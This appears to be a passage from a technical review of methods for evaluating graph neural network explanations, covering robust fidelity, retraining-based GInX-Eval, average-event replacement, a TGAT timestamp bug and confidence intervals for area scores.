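robust fid+ = (1/N) Σᵢ ( P(Gᵢ) − P(Gᵢ ∖ S(Xᵢ, α₁)) )

robust loss− = (1/N) Σᵢ ( P(Gᵢ) − P(Xᵢ ∪ S(Gᵢ∖Xᵢ, α₂)) )

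A good explanation has a high robust fid+ and a low robust loss−. Setting α₁ to 1 and α₂ to 0 gives the ordinary measures. If α₁ is 0 and α₂ is 1, the graph doesn't change, so every explanation scores 0. The researchers set α₁ to 0.1 and α₂ to 0.9, and average over 50 random selections. With these values, if a graph has 30 edges and the explanation has 5, the ordinary test of sufficiency deletes the other 25 edges, while the robust test deletes two or three of them.

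They tested the measures on four datasets where a known pattern determines the label. They removed some edges from the correct explanation and added wrong ones, then checked whether each measure ranked the altered explanations by their distance from the correct one. In the table, 1 means a perfect ranking and −1 a reversed one. GCN and GIN are two common designs for static graph networks.

| Model and dataset | Ordinary fid+ | Robust fid+ | Ordinary loss− | Robust loss− |
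|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | −0.23 | 0.99 | −0.21 | 0.99 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | −0.10 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| GCN, MUTAG | 0.19 | 1.00 | −0.28 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | −0.20 | 1.00 | −0.23 | 1.00 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | −1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| GIN, MUTAG | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

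The robust measures rank the explanations almost perfectly in seven settings and almost exactly backwards in the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid. The paper suggests that GIN generalizes poorly there because it was designed to classify whole graphs, while this task is to classify nodes. But GIN's test accuracy on Tree-Grid was 97%, compared with 94% for GCN. GIN may instead recognize the nodes by something other than the complete grid, in which case the planted pattern is the wrong explanation for this model.

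Explanation size probably contributes to the near-perfect rankings. Within each comparison, the share of wrong edges stayed fixed while the researchers removed more and more correct ones, so the worse explanations were also smaller. Robust fid+ deletes a tenth of the explanation, so it deletes fewer edges from a smaller one and would tend to fall even if every edge mattered equally. The ordinary measures had a similar advantage and still did badly in several settings, so the robust ones seem better. But the test doesn't show how well they rank explanations of equal size, which is what they must do in a fidelity-sparsity curve.

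The choice of α also matters. On Tree-Cycles, robust fid+ began to give worse explanations higher scores once α₁ rose above 0.2. The researchers could see this because they knew the correct explanations, but someone evaluating explanations of Wikipedia edits doesn't know them and so can't choose α this way.

For one molecule, the paper compares the correct explanation with a deliberately wrong one. The wrong explanation scores better on the ordinary measures, with a higher fid+ (0.70 against 0.62) and a lower loss (−0.03 against 0.63). With the robust measures, the correct explanation scores better, but by smaller margins (0.09 against 0.06 for fid+ and 0.30 against 0.35 for the loss).

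Robust fidelity still requires a control for size because, according to the paper, the whole graph still gets a trivially good score. A robust curve with 50 random selections at each of 16 sizes would also take 800 runs of the model per prediction instead of 16. None of the temporal graph comparisons in the earlier sections uses these measures, so it is unknown whether they would change the rankings.

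### Retraining the model on reduced inputs

Another remedy is to train the model on the altered inputs, so that they are no longer unfamiliar. ROAR, a benchmark for image classifiers, removes the parts of the images that an explainer ranks highest, retrains the model and measures how much accuracy it loses. Amara and colleagues adapted the idea to graphs in *GInX-Eval*, using fine-tuning, which continues the training of the existing model:

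1. The explainer ranks the edges of every graph in the training and test sets.
2. The evaluator deletes the top tenth of the ranked edges from every graph, then the top two tenths, and so on.
3. At each share t, the evaluator fine-tunes the original model on the reduced training graphs and measures its error rate on the reduced test graphs. This error rate is the GInX score.

A second score, EdgeRank, measures whether the most informative edges come first:

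EdgeRank = Σₜ (1 − t) · ( GInX(t + 0.1) − GInX(t) ), for t = 0, 0.1, …, 0.8

If the error rate jumps from 10% to 50% when the first tenth of the edges is removed and then stays there, EdgeRank is 0.40. If the same jump happens only as the removed share goes from 0.8 to 0.9, EdgeRank is 0.08. Each rise is multiplied by one minus the share already removed when it begins, much as a successful explanation of size s adds 1 − s to the cumulative area. Rearranging the sum shows that EdgeRank is roughly the area under the error curve minus its starting height.

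On graph classification, many popular explainers, including gradient-based ones, did no better than a random choice of edges. GNNExplainer, PGM-Explainer and most methods that learn to generate explanations did better. The gradient method Saliency had ranked first in *GraphFramEx*, an earlier benchmark by Amara and other colleagues. That benchmark tested explanations of how single nodes are classified, so fine-tuning isn't the only possible reason for the different result.

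*GInX-Eval* also reports cases where ordinary fidelity contradicts the known explanations. On the MNISTbin dataset, an artificial explainer that gives high importance to exactly the edges outside the known explanation had the highest fidelity. On BA-2Motifs, random importance scores did. However, the explanations differed in size, because the researchers cut the real explainers' output to ten edges but left the artificial explanations whole. If the known explanation is small, the edges outside it make up most of the graph, and keeping them would preserve many predictions. The results are good evidence against comparing fidelity at unequal sizes, but weaker evidence of distribution shift.

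After retraining, though, the evaluator is no longer testing the model that was explained. Suppose the target model relies only on Student B's post on Math 1, although another post carries the same information. Deleting the Math 1 post changes the original model's prediction. A retrained model can learn to use the other post and lose no accuracy, so the Math 1 post would look unimportant. Retraining measures how much useful information the deleted parts contained, which can differ from what the original model used. Amara and colleagues similarly note that accuracy may stay level while correlated edges are removed, then drop suddenly when the last of them is gone.

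*Towards Robust Fidelity* points out that evaluators often have no way to retrain the model they are explaining, and Amara and colleagues don't propose their procedure for routine use because it takes too much computation. Temporal graphs would add another difficulty. An evaluator can remove part of one molecule without affecting the others, but a single event in a temporal graph belongs to the histories of many predictions and may also be a training example.

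### Average events in place of deleted ones

Sussek and Heindorf keep the model fixed and compare two ways of removing events: deletion and their own variant, which replaces each removed event with an average one. The table shows the areas for −|P(G) − P(X)|, first with deletion and then with replacement. Values closer to zero are better.

| Explainer | TGAT, MOOC | TGN, MOOC | TGAT, Wikipedia | TGAT, Reddit |
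|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-GNNExplainer | −0.317; −0.238 | −0.210; −0.283 | −0.130; −0.086 | −0.227; −0.171 |
| TempME | −0.079; −0.119 | −0.140; −0.251 | −0.056; −0.041 | −0.082; −0.062 |
| Event Explainer | −0.067; −0.097 | −0.074; −0.115 | −0.048; −0.027 | −0.084; −0.059 |
| Feature Explainer | −0.067; −0.077 | −0.049; −0.085 | −0.045; −0.028 | −0.082; −0.057 |

The order of the explainers is nearly the same either way. T-GNNExplainer is always last, and only explainers whose areas were already close change places. This supports the main result that the Shapley-based explainers do best on this score.

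Replacing events with average ones improves every area on Wikipedia and Reddit but worsens seven of the eight on MOOC. This suggests that average events don't simply remove the distribution shift, since they would then probably help on every dataset. A history full of events with identical features and time gaps is also unlike real data, and on MOOC it may be the more misleading input.

Replacement also suits the Event Explainer, which uses average events to estimate Shapley values. Its results with deletion are therefore better evidence that it finds important events.

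Other scores depend much more on the removal method. With TGAT on MOOC, T-GNNExplainer went from last to first on the logit score when the researchers switched from deletion to replacement, as its area rose from −1.23 to 0.77. It also went from last to first on the score for closeness to the true label, where its area rose from −0.56 to −0.17.

### The timestamp fault in TGAT

Sussek and Heindorf also found an error in a commonly used implementation of TGAT. They built a synthetic dataset in which the model has to predict the current time from the recent events around two nodes, A and B. All features are zero, and every time difference is 1. TGAT is supposed to use only time differences, so it should be unable to distinguish time 10 from time 40. A two-layer TGAT nevertheless made accurate predictions, even on test data.

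The Event Explainer consistently gave high importance to an event between B and a node called H, which had no earlier events. The Feature Explainer traced most of that importance to H's node features. These features were zero at the start, so information had to be reaching H from somewhere else. The researchers then found the cause in the code, where the artificial events that fill empty places in a node's list of neighbors all have time 0. Since H has no real neighbors, the model spreads its attention evenly over these artificial events. At time 30, they appear to be 29 steps older than H's event with B, which took place at time 29. The model can get the current time from that difference.

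Sussek and Heindorf attribute the sharp drop in TGAT's fidelity curves to the same artificial events. After a deletion, these events can give the model a time difference that was not in the original history.

On the synthetic dataset, the explainer that led to the real mechanism had the largest area. With deletion, the model's prediction moved by an average of 0.27 time steps for the Feature Explainer, 6.2 for the Event Explainer, 15.8 for T-GNNExplainer and 17.4 for TempME. This is a better test than a pattern planted in the data because the known mechanism is in the model itself. However, it is only one artificial task, and the Feature Explainer had an advantage because it could keep part of an event.

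### Approximate model calls

Approximations in an explainer's search can also lower its area. T-GNNExplainer searches with an approximation of the target model, but the evaluator scores the result with the real model. In an early version of their paper, Gomm and colleagues say that the approximation uses only past events within a k-hop neighborhood and processes events in batches. They suggest that the resulting errors may reduce fid−.

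For example, the approximation might give a set of events a logit of 0.4, which preserves a "yes", while the real model gives it −0.2. The explainer would return the set as sufficient, and the evaluator would count it as a failure. Searching more can make this worse, because the set with the highest approximate score among hundreds tested probably has an inflated score. CoDy also uses approximate calls for speed, but its two-stage procedure includes a confirmation step.

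In the published version, Gomm and colleagues suggest that the approximation may explain T-GNNExplainer's low AUFSC−. It can't be the whole reason, because the smaller areas for correct predictions on messages and Wikipedia come from larger explanations. The approximation is a more plausible cause on the forums dataset, where T-GNNExplainer preserved only 57% of correct predictions. An evaluator could check by running both the approximation and the real model on every returned explanation and counting how often the two predict different labels.

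### Known answers and human readers

The tests on planted patterns, where the correct explanation is known, show that ordinary fidelity can rank explanations badly. They are weaker evidence about areas, because most of them score explanations one at a time or at unequal sizes. On BA-Shapes, one of the datasets in GNNX-Bench, the counterfactual explainer that flipped more labels also chose fewer edges from the known explanation. A direct test would rank several explainers by area on data with planted patterns, then compare that ranking with one based on how many correct events each explainer finds at the same sizes.

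Such a test still assumes that the model uses the planted pattern. High accuracy makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. TGAT, for example, made accurate predictions by using a timestamp error. The test would be more reliable on models whose mechanism researchers have built in or confirmed.

There is even less evidence on whether a larger area helps people. Gomm and colleagues leave user studies to future work, and the chemists who preferred CF²'s larger explanation of a mutagenic molecule judged only one example. A study could give participants explanations with the same number of events from two methods and ask them to predict how the model's output would change if a particular event were missing. If the method with the larger area didn't lead to better predictions, its advantage would matter little to those participants.

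### How many predictions an area needs

Even a valid measure has sampling error, because evaluators explain only some of a model's predictions. Saha and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Certified Evaluation of Model-Level Explanations for Graph Neural Networks*, derive confidence intervals for a related measure, the Greedy Gain Area (GGA). It concerns explanations of a whole class, such as mutagenic molecules, which consist of K typical patterns. A pattern covers a graph if the model's internal representations of the two are close enough. The evaluator first takes the pattern that covers the most graphs, then the one that adds the most new graphs, and so on. If αⱼ is the share covered by the first j patterns, then

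GGA = (1/K) Σⱼ αⱼ

Like AUFSC, GGA is the area under a cumulative curve, but the horizontal axis is the number of patterns and the height is coverage instead of fidelity. Three patterns that bring total coverage to 60%, then 80%, then 90% have a GGA of 0.77.

With n graphs, the error in the estimated GGA is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no larger than

√( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) )

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the error of an average of bounded values, to each point on the curve. It then adds the chances of failure at the K points, so the limit holds for all of them at once. The error in the area can't exceed the largest error on the curve. The proof treats the order of the patterns as fixed. In practice, the evaluator may choose the order using the same graphs, which can make the estimate slightly too high.

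Such intervals can be wide. For mutagenic molecules, the explainers PAGE, XGNN and GNNInterpreter had GGAs of 0.72, 0.71 and 0.34, each ±0.15, so GNNInterpreter clearly scored lower. For non-mutagenic molecules, XGNN scored 0.83 and GNNInterpreter 0.51, but their intervals of ±0.235 overlap. Under the formula, intervals of that width imply only about 54 graphs in the class. Not all the published intervals follow the formula. Coverage for one class of film-actor networks has an interval of ±0.018, which would require about 5,700 graphs, but the whole dataset has 1,500.

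The same inequality gives a simpler interval for AUFSC. Each prediction contributes zᵢ(1 − sᵢ), which is always between 0 and 1, so the evaluator can apply it directly to the average, without the factor K. The 95% interval is then ±√( ln(40) / (2N) ):

| Predictions explained | Interval around the area |
|---|---|
| 11 | ±0.41 |
| 100 | ±0.14 |
| 200 | ±0.10 |
| 1,000 | ±0.04 |
| 5,000 | ±0.02 |

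This also holds for a swept curve of preserved or changed labels if the evaluator divides the area by the range of sizes. A finer grid doesn't narrow the interval, because even 151 points on a curve all come from the same prediction. The interval is twice as wide for differences in probability, and there is no such guarantee for logits because they are unbounded.

These intervals are cautious because they don't depend on any assumption about how the scores vary. An evaluator who computes an area for each prediction can get a narrower interval from the spread of those areas. With 200 predictions and an area near 0.5, the narrower interval would be about ±0.07.

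Comparing two explainers on the same predictions narrows the interval further. Suppose explainers A and B both return very small explanations for 200 predictions. Both succeed on 66, only A succeeds on 14, and only B succeeds on 6, so their areas are about 0.40 and 0.36. If the evaluator treats the two results as independent, the difference of 0.04 has an interval of about ±0.10. Using the difference on each prediction reduces this to ±0.04, and the interval still just includes zero. The t-tests that Liu and colleagues ran at separate explanation sizes don't provide an interval for the area as a whole.

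Gomm and colleagues publish their areas without intervals, but they appear to have used about 200 predictions per setting. GreeDy tests events in groups of ten, and with three of its four policies the average number of calls is always a multiple of 0.05, which is ten divided by 200. With that many predictions, a difference between CoDy and GreeDy would have an interval of roughly ±0.07 to ±0.10 if the results were independent. For TGN with the spatio-temporal policy, only one of the six differences is larger than that. It is 0.13, on incorrect Wikipedia predictions, where GreeDy's published results are identical for two different target models. The other five range from −0.01 to 0.06, and results for each prediction could show whether any of these five are reliable.

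All these intervals assume that the predictions are independent. Predictions about the same Wikipedia page share much of their history, so 200 of them may contain less information than 200 unrelated ones. Resampling whole pages or users instead of single predictions would account for this dependence. The evaluator would also have to train the target model several times and repeat the comparison to find out whether a ranking holds beyond one trained model.
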